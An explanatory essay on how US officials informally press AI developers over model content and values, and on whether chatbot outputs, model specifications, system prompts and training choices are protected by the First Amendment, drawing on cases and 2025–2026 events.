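# Informal government pressure on AI developers' content and value choices

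## How governments press AI developers without passing a law

Jawboning is the use of persuasion or threats by officials, rather than law, to get a private company to change what it says or carries. In an early American example from *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026), President Kennedy held down steel prices in the 1960s by threatening the steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts. People now use the word mainly for pressure on companies that carry other people's speech, especially social media platforms. Since 2025, officials have used the same methods on AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which train the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

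The legal question is whether officials may push a company to change what its model says, or the values it trains into the model, when they could not order the change by law. American courts have partly answered this. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the National Rifle Association could sue a New York financial regulator for allegedly threatening banks and insurers to make them stop doing business with it, because an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly".

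Persuasion without a threat is different. Volokh (2025), a First Amendment scholar who was one of the NRA's lawyers in that case, gave a Senate committee the example of a national security official who warns a newspaper that a story will get intelligence sources killed and asks the editors to hold it. The editors may welcome the warning, and the request probably breaks no rule if nothing in the context makes it a threat. But Volokh also pointed out that people who receive such requests often cannot tell whether there is an unspoken threat behind them.

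### Where a developer's choices enter a model

A developer shapes a chatbot's answers at several points, from months before release to just before the user reads a reply. An official who wants different answers can press the developer to make changes at any of them.

- Training data is the mass of text from which a model first learns to predict words, and the selection determines which facts, opinions and styles the model can readily reproduce.
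- Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, changes how it tends to behave: which requests it refuses, for instance, or how it handles a contested political question.
- A model specification is the developer's written statement of how the model should behave and what it should value (some developers call it a constitution), and a new version changes the target at which fine-tuning aims.
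- A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, so an edit changes behavior at once without any retraining.
- Output filters are separate programs that check an answer and can block it, which changes what reaches the user and leaves the model as it was.
- A usage policy consists of contract terms on what customers may not do with the model, and it changes who may use the model for what.

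How easily official influence can be traced depends on which part of the system the developer changes. A senator who objects to one false answer may be satisfied with a filter. An official who objects to a model's politics wants changes to the specification and the fine-tuning, which would affect a great many conversations in ways that outsiders could hardly connect to any one request. Changing the system prompt falls between the two, since a company can rewrite it in an afternoon and restore the old one the next day.

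Commentators disagree about whether these choices count as the developer's own speech. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, treats selecting training data, setting alignment objectives (what the developer trains the model to aim for) and shaping guardrails as editorial decisions that the First Amendment protects. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that developers train models to favor some content and inhibit other content, and sometimes give a chatbot a personality, but says one can reasonably deny that applying moderation guidelines expresses anything. According to Reason (2026), First Amendment experts still disagree about whether a usage policy is speech or conduct.

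### The channels of pressure

Governments can press AI developers through public criticism, private requests, demand letters, purchasing terms and exclusion from government contracts. These are listed roughly in order of how much a company stands to lose, from least to most, but a phone call from the White House can easily matter more than a formal letter from a single senator.

Any official can criticize a developer publicly, and legislators do so most freely because many of them have few other means of pressure. In November 2025, after Google's language model Gemma invented criminal allegations against her, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee accused Google of a long history of "targeting, censoring, and smearing conservatives" in a statement from her office, *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025). Such criticism is government speech, in which the government may choose its own viewpoint.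 It becomes more worrying when the critic also holds power over the target. Calvert (2026), in *The JAWBONE Act*, recounts that Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, said of a late-night host's remarks that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". AI developers need no broadcasting license, but they do answer to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Sperry (2026), in *Censorship-by-Proxy*, argues that the Trump administration now runs its pressure on speech through the FTC and the FCC.

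Private requests come mostly from the White House and the executive agencies. The best documented so far concern the release and testing of models, not the opinions models express, but they show how such requests work. On June 12, 2026, the administration used a formal power, export control, against two of Anthropic's strongest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, described the order as cutting off users abroad, while NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic withdrew the models entirely. Two weeks later the White House made an informal request instead, asking OpenAI to limit its next model to a small number of government-approved partners, according to an unnamed source cited in CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied.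 Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, and the company said publicly that such gatekeeping should not become the norm.

No public account of the request includes an explicit threat, but OpenAI had just watched the government use compulsory powers on its closest rival and was unlikely to take the request as friendly advice. Volokh draws a comparison with labor law, where courts judge what an employer tells workers about unions in light of the workers' economic dependence, because dependent people hear implications that others would dismiss. He suggests that the same reasoning may apply to officials who address companies they regulate.

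Government requests continued through the autumn. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

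A demand letter is a formal request for documents or answers from an official who can investigate or sue the recipient. State attorneys general send the most, along with members of Congress and, more recently, local prosecutors. In December 2025 a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general wrote to 13 companies asking for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers. Connecticut Attorney General William Tong said in a release from his office that the letter represented a consensus of nearly every attorney general in the country. Some letters directly concern political content. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* covers one in which Missouri's attorney general objected to how chatbots ranked President Trump.

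The newest example is an unusually specific letter about chatbots and gun violence, which 21 prosecutors sent to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several other companies on December 3, 2026, as reported in ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They asked the companies to retool chatbots so that users could not get tips on illegally modifying a firearm or buying one without a background check. They also wanted human review of high-risk conversations and a "crisis protocol" that users could not switch off by calling the conversation role-play. Part of their complaint about OpenAI was that its policies bar using ChatGPT for weapons development, procurement or use but never mention firearms by name. The requests therefore covered fine-tuning, filters and usage policy. The prosecutors also asked for meetings, and ABC News reported no threat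 of prosecution.

A subpoena is stronger than a letter because the recipient cannot simply ignore it. Several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 in an inquiry into the safety of ChatGPT's users, just after the company had filed for an initial public offering.

Governments can press AI developers through purchasing terms, and the federal executive is the buyer that matters most. A July 2025 presidential order against "woke AI" led to contract terms that require language models to meet two standards, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Although a company can decline the sale, these terms may put more pressure on developers than a subpoena would, because a developer that wants federal business has a reason to adjust its model before anyone complains. Lakier told a columnist published in The Spokesman-Review that withholding federal money over disfavored outputs seemed to be unconstitutional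 jawboning.

The last step is to exclude a company from contracts, so that it loses business it already has. Only the president or a procurement agency can do this. According to the complaint, as summarized in Özden (2026), *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, the government did this to Anthropic in 2026 in a dispute over limits on military use. It designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a supplier's product from defense systems, and told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

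Officials of both parties use these tools. The Biden administration pressed social media companies over posts about COVID-19. Lakier believes that no earlier administration used financial and regulatory threats against disfavored speech as aggressively as the current one, though she concedes that nobody can measure the practice confidently.

### What the First Amendment forbids

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. If OpenAI trains its model to avoid a subject, users have no constitutional complaint, but a state that orders OpenAI to do so needs a justification that a court will accept. This makes jawboning, or informal pressure, attractive to officials. An official who gets the company to act "voluntarily" can have the subject suppressed without any apparent government censorship.

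The two prohibitions that matter most for AI are on viewpoint discrimination and compelled speech. Viewpoint discrimination is government action that treats speech worse because of the opinion it expresses. A statute that let chatbots praise a president but not criticize one would be a clear example. Compelled speech occurs when the government forces a private speaker to say something. In the classic case, *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled that public schools could not make children salute the flag.

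When someone challenges a restriction, the court decides how strictly to test it, which lawyers call the level of scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than that interest requires. Courts apply this test to most rules based on the content of speech, and few of those rules survive it. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass because it requires only an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the rule and that interest. Courts generally apply it to rules that operate regardless of the message, and they have often applied it to restrictions on software. In the cases that *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) reviews, courts disagreed about whether a program was speech but upheld the restrictions because the government was regulating what the program did.

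Officials may sometimes use pressure to get what they could also order, because some speech, including true threats and many defamatory falsehoods, gets little or no protection. Blackburn complained to Google about a fabricated criminal accusation, which defamation law exists to address, though applying it to a chatbot is difficult. She also charged that Google's products are hostile to conservatives. That complaint concerns viewpoint, and no legislature could fix it by ordering Google to be friendlier. The prosecutors' gun letter is harder to classify. A government can restrict help with an illegal firearm conversion much more easily than general talk about guns, but a cautious company might cut back on both.

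### Why informal pressure is hard to police

Anyone affected by a statute can read it and challenge it in court, often before it takes effect. According to Calvert, informal pressure tends to occur in emails, phone calls and closed meetings, so people who want to challenge it have nothing to attach to a complaint.

The White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models illustrates this kind of pressure, although it deals with testing rather than content. Officials finished it by their August 1, 2026 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it gives the government a 30-day preview of new models, that its benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but the public still had not seen the framework on September 10, according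 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

FIRE, a free speech advocacy group, says that only the government and the platform know when an official has intervened, and that neither usually wants to disclose it. A developer with export licenses, contracts or a stock offering at stake has good reason to comply quietly. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* that ordinary Americans cannot count on such companies to stand up to the government on their behalf.

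Even when government pressure is public, it can be unclear whether it caused a company's decision. After Blackburn's letter, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its web tool for trying out models. Google said Gemma had never been meant for factual questions from consumers, and Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) noted that developers could still reach the model through Google's programming interface. The timing suggests that the letter caused the removal, though Google's reason could also be true. Blackburn was unsatisfied and wrote again that month, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025). A user who sued to get Gemma back would have to prove that the letter caused the removal. The plaintiffs failed to prove a similar link in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court case about the Biden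 administration's pressure on social media.

Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the JAWBONE Act in June 2026. The bill would require agencies to post summaries of certain communications with social media companies, broadcasters and AI providers on a public website, and it would let victims sue over attempted coercion even if it failed. It would not restrict requests that carry no threat, though it would make some of them public.

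For now, challengers must rely on three existing doctrines. The rule against coercion bars officials from acting in a way that a reasonable recipient could take as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions bars the government from granting a benefit on the condition that the recipient give up a constitutional right outside the funded activity. The rule against retaliation bars the government from taking adverse action against people because of their protected speech.

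Each of these depends on there being protected speech, and the Supreme Court had never ruled on the output of language models as of 2025, when *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* appeared. The paper predicts that a court would protect either the outputs or the work of developing the models, and it advises policymakers to plan for a high level of protection.

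## Whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech

A court must first decide whether a chatbot's answers are protected, because *NRA v. Vullo* limits only pressure for things that officials could not order directly. If a state could lawfully order a developer to change a chatbot's answer, an official who gets the same change with a phone call has not evaded the First Amendment. Contract conditions raise the same issue, since a term can make a company give up a constitutional right only if the company has that right. The issue does not arise when officials punish a developer for its own testimony or press releases, because those are plainly speech. But much of the pressure concerns what the models write, and American law has not settled whether that is protected.

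Even if chatbots' answers were protected speech, threats, defamation, incitement and obscenity would remain punishable, according to *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Even within these categories, officials may not pick targets by viewpoint. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court said that a government may outlaw libel but may not outlaw only the libel that criticizes the government. Protection mostly means that the government must give a judge a good reason for restricting speech.

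A hypothetical case shows how the competing theories differ. A resident asks a chatbot whether the governor handled last month's flood competently, and the model answers that the governor was negligent and ought to resign. Nobody at the developer wrote, expected or agrees with that answer. The governor's chief of staff then calls the company, mentions that the attorney general has been taking an interest in it, and asks it to get rid of the answer.

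### The developer as speaker

The company is the obvious candidate for the speaker. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, concede that a model has no self to express, but point out that somebody builds it and that courts already protect the speech of corporations. They compare the developer to a newspaper's founding publisher, who may write none of the articles but shapes what the paper prints by hiring reporters and setting newsroom procedures. A developer shapes a model's answers by choosing which sources to train on and by using human feedback to correct the results.

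In *AI + 1A*, Barthold argues that the public's reaction to Google's Gemini supports treating AI output as expression. In early 2024, Gemini's image generator drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People treated the pictures as Google's own strange opinions, and Google changed the product. But people also blame a carmaker for bad brakes, so their anger is weak evidence that the pictures were expression.

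The best legal support for treating a chatbot's answers as protected speech comes from a case about social media. Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could moderate users' posts, and NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged both. The federal appeals court that covers Texas held that moderation was "not speech" at all. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court said this was wrong, at least for Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. It said that choosing and arranging third-party posts is expressive activity, like filling a newspaper's opinion page, even if the compiler has no clear message. The Court relied on *Hurley* (1995), in which the organizers of a Boston St. Patrick's Day parade admitted nearly everyone and still had a right to keep out a gay and lesbian group.

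The Court also rejected Texas's reason for its law, which was to protect a diversity of ideas. A government may enforce competition law, but it may not force private speakers to present views they reject in order to balance public debate. This matters for political pressure on AI companies because officials who think chatbots lean left tend to ask for balance. If a chatbot's answers are the developer's expression, a state cannot justify an order by saying it wants more balanced answers.

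*Moody* gives weaker support for treating a chatbot's answers as protected speech than it may seem to. NetChoice had challenged the two laws as a whole, and the justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had examined only the main feeds and had not weighed the laws' unconstitutional applications against their constitutional ones. They cautioned that delivering direct messages might involve too little editorial choice to count as expression, and that a company can be speaking in one part of its business and not in another. Law schools, for example, are not speaking when they host military recruiters. Barthold acknowledges that the passage on feeds was not necessary to the ruling, though a majority joined it to guide the lower courts. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC (Electronic Privacy Information Center),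 reads the case narrowly, as covering curation that follows a company's own guidelines.

The lower courts are still working out what *Moody* means. The Florida case was headed for trial in June 2026, according to *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) on Techdirt, a technology blog critical of such laws. In August, a federal court in San Jose treated blocking posts as protected and recommending them as unprotected, a distinction that Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacked. It is hard to say how that distinction would apply to chatbots. A refusal to answer looks like a block, but an answer the model has just composed does not look much like a recommended post.

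Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* and wrote separately about cases that might come out differently. One was an algorithm that shows users whatever it predicts they will like. In another, a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave a language model to decide what is hateful. In a passage quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights would then have made an expressive choice at all. She did not answer the question, but it applies with more force to chatbots, because they write text rather than sort what other people have written.

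The flood answer is therefore a hard case for anyone who treats the company as the speaker, and Volokh and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with outputs that nobody could have predicted. They discuss the legal scholar Dan Burk's comparison of AI text to patterns in clouds or the sound in a seashell, which people find meaningful although nobody meant anything by them. They think this goes too far, since developers train models to produce text that people understand and to favor some kinds of it. But they also see a danger in protecting every decision that influences speech. Hiring, firing and budgeting all influence what a corporation says, and presumably the First Amendment does not protect all of that.

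Barthold has fewer doubts that a chatbot's answers are protected. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and no librarian knows every view on the shelves, yet nobody would deny protection to the painting or the library. The library comparison is more useful, but it is not exact. A librarian who has not read a book still decided to shelve it, and its author meant what it says, whereas nobody decided to include the chatbot's sentence about the governor or meant what it says.

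The developer's claim looks stronger if one considers the government's demand rather than the chatbot's answer. To reliably prevent that answer, the company would have to adopt a rule about how its model discusses the governor, or officials in general, and such a rule resembles the editorial policies in *Moody*. On that view, the chief of staff's call is coercion, just as it would be if the call had gone to a newspaper. The drawback is that the right belongs to the company, so a developer that would rather keep the attorney general happy can give it up without asking the chatbot's users.

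### The user's right to read and to write

Volokh and colleagues think the strongest argument for protecting a chatbot's answers is based on the rights of its users. The public has a First Amendment interest in receiving information, whoever or whatever produces it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that addressees return a card before the Post Office would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The Court relied on the addressees' rights, although the sender was a foreign government. Similarly, a state that banned Aristotle's books would violate his readers' rights, even though he has no constitutional rights himself. Volokh and colleagues conclude that a law restricting AI output that criticizes the government or discusses abortion would keep users from arguments they might need for their political decisions.

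The flood answer is an easy case under this theory. The source of the opinion does not matter, because the resident wanted it and can weigh it like any other. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* makes a similar argument, relying on the Supreme Court's decision protecting violent video games. Players produce much of what happens in such a game by interacting with its characters, and the Court still protected the result. AEI concludes that the test is whether the material communicates something, and that a person need not have composed it at the moment it appears.

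Barthold uses *Smith v. California* (1959) to dispute the view that users have a right only to whatever is left once the government has regulated the developer. Los Angeles had punished a bookseller for possessing an obscene book. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because booksellers liable for every book in their shops would stock fewer, which would also burden the public. This reasoning fits informal pressure well. The chief of staff's call formally concerns only the developer, but residents asking about the flood would get less informative answers.

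The precedents for a listener's right are less clear than its advocates would like. Barthold concedes that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the other half of a speaker's right to speak, which would not protect a chatbot's answers if the model is not a speaker. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which contains some of the strongest language about receiving ideas, was partly a decision about privacy in the home. The law professors Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik would limit the right to communications that humans generate. Lawrence Lessig, also a law professor, cites a court decision upholding a ban on campaign spending by certain noncitizens, and infers that having listeners does not make all political speech protected. Volokh and colleagues reply that the decision rests on special rules about foreigners in elections, and that text can be valuable to its readers even if its source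 has no rights. Their argument is stronger, because *Lamont* would make little sense if a reader's right depended on the sender's rights.

People also use chatbots to write. Volokh and colleagues compare the model to a camera. Several federal appeals courts have recognized a right to record police officers in public because the recording can become part of what the person later tells others, although the camera itself expresses nothing. A resident who asks a chatbot to draft a letter demanding the governor's resignation uses it in much the same way, and a rule that made the model refuse would interfere with the resident's own speech. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, said that users also help develop the information a chatbot gives them. On that view, even the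 answer to a simple question would be partly the user's work.

The weakness of the listener's right is its breadth. If a willing reader is enough, nearly everything a chatbot produces is protected, including text that nobody endorses. Volokh and colleagues allow that AI speech might face slightly more restriction in some situations, possibly through required disclosures. Megan Iorio of EPIC took a middle position at the September panel. She said that some of what developers do to build chatbots is expressive but a lot of it is not, and the hard part is telling which is which. She also said that officials who want to control the viewpoints people encounter are the danger closest to the core of the First Amendment, so even a relatively cautious advocate would probably object to the call about the flood.

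### Speech tools without a speaker

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, observes that developers build models like ChatGPT to be able to say almost anything, including things that neither the company nor the user has thought of or endorsed. He therefore treats unforeseen opinions as the normal case, and argues that when such a model answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. He rejects the comparison to video games because a game's makers design it to convey something in particular.

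Salib still sees limits on what the government may do. The First Amendment also protects activities that help people speak and listen, though less strongly than it protects speech itself, so a court would still review rules on chatbot output but would not apply its strictest test. Salib thinks laws on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks have to limit what models can say, and wants to leave room for those laws.

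The governor would probably lose under this approach as well. Intermediate scrutiny, the nearest familiar standard, requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and escaping criticism is not one. But few officials would give that as their reason. The chief of staff could say that false claims about flood relief were keeping people from applying for help, and ask the company to make its model more careful about the state's response to the disaster. Under strict scrutiny, a court would ask why the state could not publish correct information instead. Under a lighter test, much would depend on whether the judge suspected a pretext. Salib's theory therefore works best against a blunt demand for silence and less well against one that officials present as a public safety measure.

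### No intention, no speech

Atkinson, who teaches business law, and the AI researchers Hwang and Morrison go further than Salib in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025). They argue that speech requires an intention to communicate, and that a language model has none because it repeatedly predicts which piece of a word is likely to come next. They find no binding American decision that protects anything created without significant, intentional human involvement. They also cite a 1983 case in which a federal appeals court declined to consider whether the free speech rights of Blackie, a talking cat, had been infringed.

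Their argument differs from others in how it treats listeners. They reason that if the output is not speech, users have no speech to receive, and so have a weak right to it or none at all. They add that protecting the output would not serve the usual purposes of free speech, such as self-government, and would make misinformation and other harms harder to regulate.

Their argument is limited to general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude, and they claim only that virtually none of these models' output is protected. They accept that a developer may be speaking through a model when it directs the model to produce a particular or distinct output. An insignificant filter is not enough, they argue, because any company could then turn its output into protected speech with very little effort.

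On this account, the flood answer has no protection. The legislature could ban chatbots from criticizing state officials, so the governor would not need the phone call. Critics consider this a decisive objection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which filed a brief with CDT in the leading case, warned that the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. Barthold cites Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, in which Soviet libraries have their old books replaced with rewritten histories, and adds that a state could rewrite a language model quickly and silently.

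The theory's alarming consequence does not prove it wrong about intention, but it seriously weakens the part of Atkinson and colleagues' argument that relies on the purposes of free speech. A state that could make every chatbot avoid criticism of its governor would considerably harm self-government, whether or not the models intend anything. The inference from "no speaker" to "no listener" is also hard to reconcile with *Lamont*, although they could reply that a human being wrote the propaganda in that case.

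Their exception for directed output leads to an odd result. A company that deliberately trained its model to attack the governor might have protection, while a company whose model did so by chance would have none. Officials would then have the most power over opinions that no one deliberately trained into the model. The exception may also give developers some defense against an order to make a model praise the governor. To obey, the company would have to direct the model toward a distinct message, which by their standard begins to look like speech, and the order would then be compelled speech. An order to stay silent about the governor, which is what the governor wants, would not obviously raise the same problem, so a state might find it easier to remove answers than to dictate them.

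### What the courts have said about chatbots

The best-known ruling on chatbot output came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. She sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI service, along with its two founders and Google. Character Technologies asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

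The two sides argued about intention much as the scholars do. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Garcia said that the company had to show some intention behind the words and had not. The company called the conversations "pure speech", for which a court need not find any particular intended message.

Judge Conway let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights, although the users were not parties to the case. But she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", and wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She also let claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead, as *The Listener's First Amendment* explains. For those claims she treated Character.AI as a product, but she did not rule that it was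 one.

The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, took the order to mean that the outputs are not protected speech because they lack human intention. This overstates the order, since Judge Conway tied her refusal to an early stage of the case and left the question open. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman suggested that the defense lawyers would take "at this stage" as an invitation to try again later. Barthold objects to the substance of Conway's reasoning, which relied on Justice Barrett's question about human choice, and complains that judges have been treating a question as if it were an answer.

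The order is also somewhat inconsistent. If the company may invoke its users' right to receive speech, the court has to decide whether there was any speech to receive, and on Volokh's approach the users' interest would largely settle that question. Judge Conway did not connect the users' right to the question of whether the output was speech. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) made the related complaint that she had ignored the full range of people whose rights were at stake.

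No higher court ruled on the order. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes that a defendant in federal court cannot automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and the parties then settled. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, a court filing of January 7, 2026 showed an agreement with the company, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases. Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026) reported on January 9 that the judge had dismissed the suit. The order remains one trial judge's provisional view, which other courts may find persuasive or ignore.

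Later cases have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the ruling concerned overlap with cases in state court and did not address speech. In September a judge ruled against Elon Musk's company xAI in its challenge to a Minnesota law on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of people. That ruling also rested on another ground, the company's wait of almost three months before suing, according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026). Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* concluded in July 2026 that courts had yet to give definitive guidance.

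A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University could affect whether a chatbot's answers are treated as protected speech. The widow of one of the victims says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

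These are private suits about deaths, and none involves an official trying to change a model's opinions. But if a judge let the widow's case proceed by holding that ChatGPT's words are not speech, that holding would also help the governor, because it would cover the answer about the flood. Courts could let such a case proceed on narrower grounds. They could find that help with planning a shooting falls within an unprotected category of speech, or that ordinary negligence law survives whatever scrutiny applies. Either ruling would leave the question of whether a chatbot's political opinions are protected for a case in which an official has tried to suppress them.

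## Whether training choices and usage rules are protected speech

A developer may have a good First Amendment claim about its published documents, training choices or contract terms even if courts decide that a chatbot's answers are not speech, so it matters exactly what an official asks the developer to change.

Judges have said little about these choices. The nearest precedents are four appeals court decisions from around 2000 about computer programs, which people can read but which also control machines.

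### What code expresses and what it does

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, in source code (the form of a program that programmers write and read) and in English instructions that translated the code almost word for word. The State Department told him Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license to export any of these descriptions, though it later exempted the paper.

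Bernstein sued and won in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government had argued that code, unlike a recipe, can run a computer without conveying information to anyone. The judges replied that a small amount of functionality does not remove the protection for speech. They added that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government the power to license speech.

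The opinion is not binding precedent, though judges can still adopt its reasoning. Less than five months after it was issued, a majority of the court's judges voted to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999).

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. What the code can do matters only when a court weighs the government's reason for restricting it. The government has to show that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

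In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was partly speech. The judges thought even object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, could be speech, because experienced programmers can read it and a novel written in it would still be a novel. But they upheld an order that barred a website from posting the program. They applied intermediate scrutiny because the order concerned only the program's ability to unlock discs. They compared it to a ban on skeleton keys, which would have nothing to do with speech even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

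The same court had gone further a year earlier in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000). The defendants sold Recurrence, a program that signaled when to buy or sell futures contracts in Swiss francs and Japanese yen. They advertised that there was "NOTHING to interpret" and told customers to follow the signals without second-guessing them. The court held that Recurrence, sold in this way, was not protected speech even though it used words, because customers were only carrying out the program's signals, much as if the signals had triggered the trades electronically. But the court said that customers who treated the signals as advice might well be receiving protected speech, and it told the trial court to narrow an injunction that covered such uses.

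Under these decisions, code is protected to the extent that people use it to communicate, and the government has more freedom to regulate what code does if its reason is unrelated to what the code conveys. The same program can both communicate and act. If a language model answers a question about interest rates and then trades currency on its own, only the answer could count as speech.

### From the specification to the weights

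A published model specification has the strongest claim to protection because it is a statement of opinion in plain English. Anthropic's, which it calls a constitution, sets out at length how the company thinks its model Claude should behave. Its main author, according to Özden, was Amanda Askell, a philosopher on the company's staff. An official has no more right to order a sentence removed from it than from a book by the company's chief executive.

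Anthropic also trains Claude on the document, and Claude uses it to generate further training examples, though the company has not published the technical details of its current method. Under the reasoning in *Junger*, the text remains protected despite this use, but the use does not extend that protection to the model. Similarly, an architect may publish plans for a building even if the city can stop people from constructing it.

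A system prompt is also ordinary English that employees write and revise, like Bernstein's English instructions, except that it addresses a machine. The *Corley* judges, explaining the Recurrence decision, said that what a programmer communicates to a computer is never protected, while what one programmer communicates to another can be. Under that test, a secret prompt has a weak claim to protection, and a published one has a stronger claim. But the test seems to fit poorly with a prompt such as "do not take sides on abortion", which is more like an editor's memo about what readers will see. If the model's answers are the company's expression, such a prompt ought to share their protection, but otherwise a secret prompt has little protection of its own.

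The argument that selecting training data is speech also depends on comparing developers to editors. Brown (2026), in *A First Amendment Right Not To Use AI for Evil?*, quotes Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, who says that developers shape a model's "worldview" by deciding which sources to trust and how much of each to use. Some of these choices are editorial judgments, such as dropping a website because the company considers it propaganda. But *Moody v. NetChoice* was about selecting posts for people to read. Almost nobody reads a training set, so choosing its contents is more like stocking a newsroom's reference library than laying out the front page. Developers also make many of their selections for routine reasons, such as removing duplicates.

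The government's reason for acting can make this weak claim much stronger. The First Amendment probably gives developers little defense against a rule that bans training on pirated books, because the rule has nothing to do with opinion. But a demand to train on fewer articles critical of the president is aimed at opinion, and a court should treat it that way even though the developer would have used the articles only as training data.

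Fine-tuning toward chosen values is probably the part of training in which a developer most resembles a speaker. *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), from FIRE, EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute and two other groups, supports Anthropic's suit against the Department of War. It quotes a sworn statement by Jared Kaplan of Anthropic that the company trains its models to judge and revise their own outputs against principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. The brief calls the resulting values the expressive choices of Anthropic's officers and employees.

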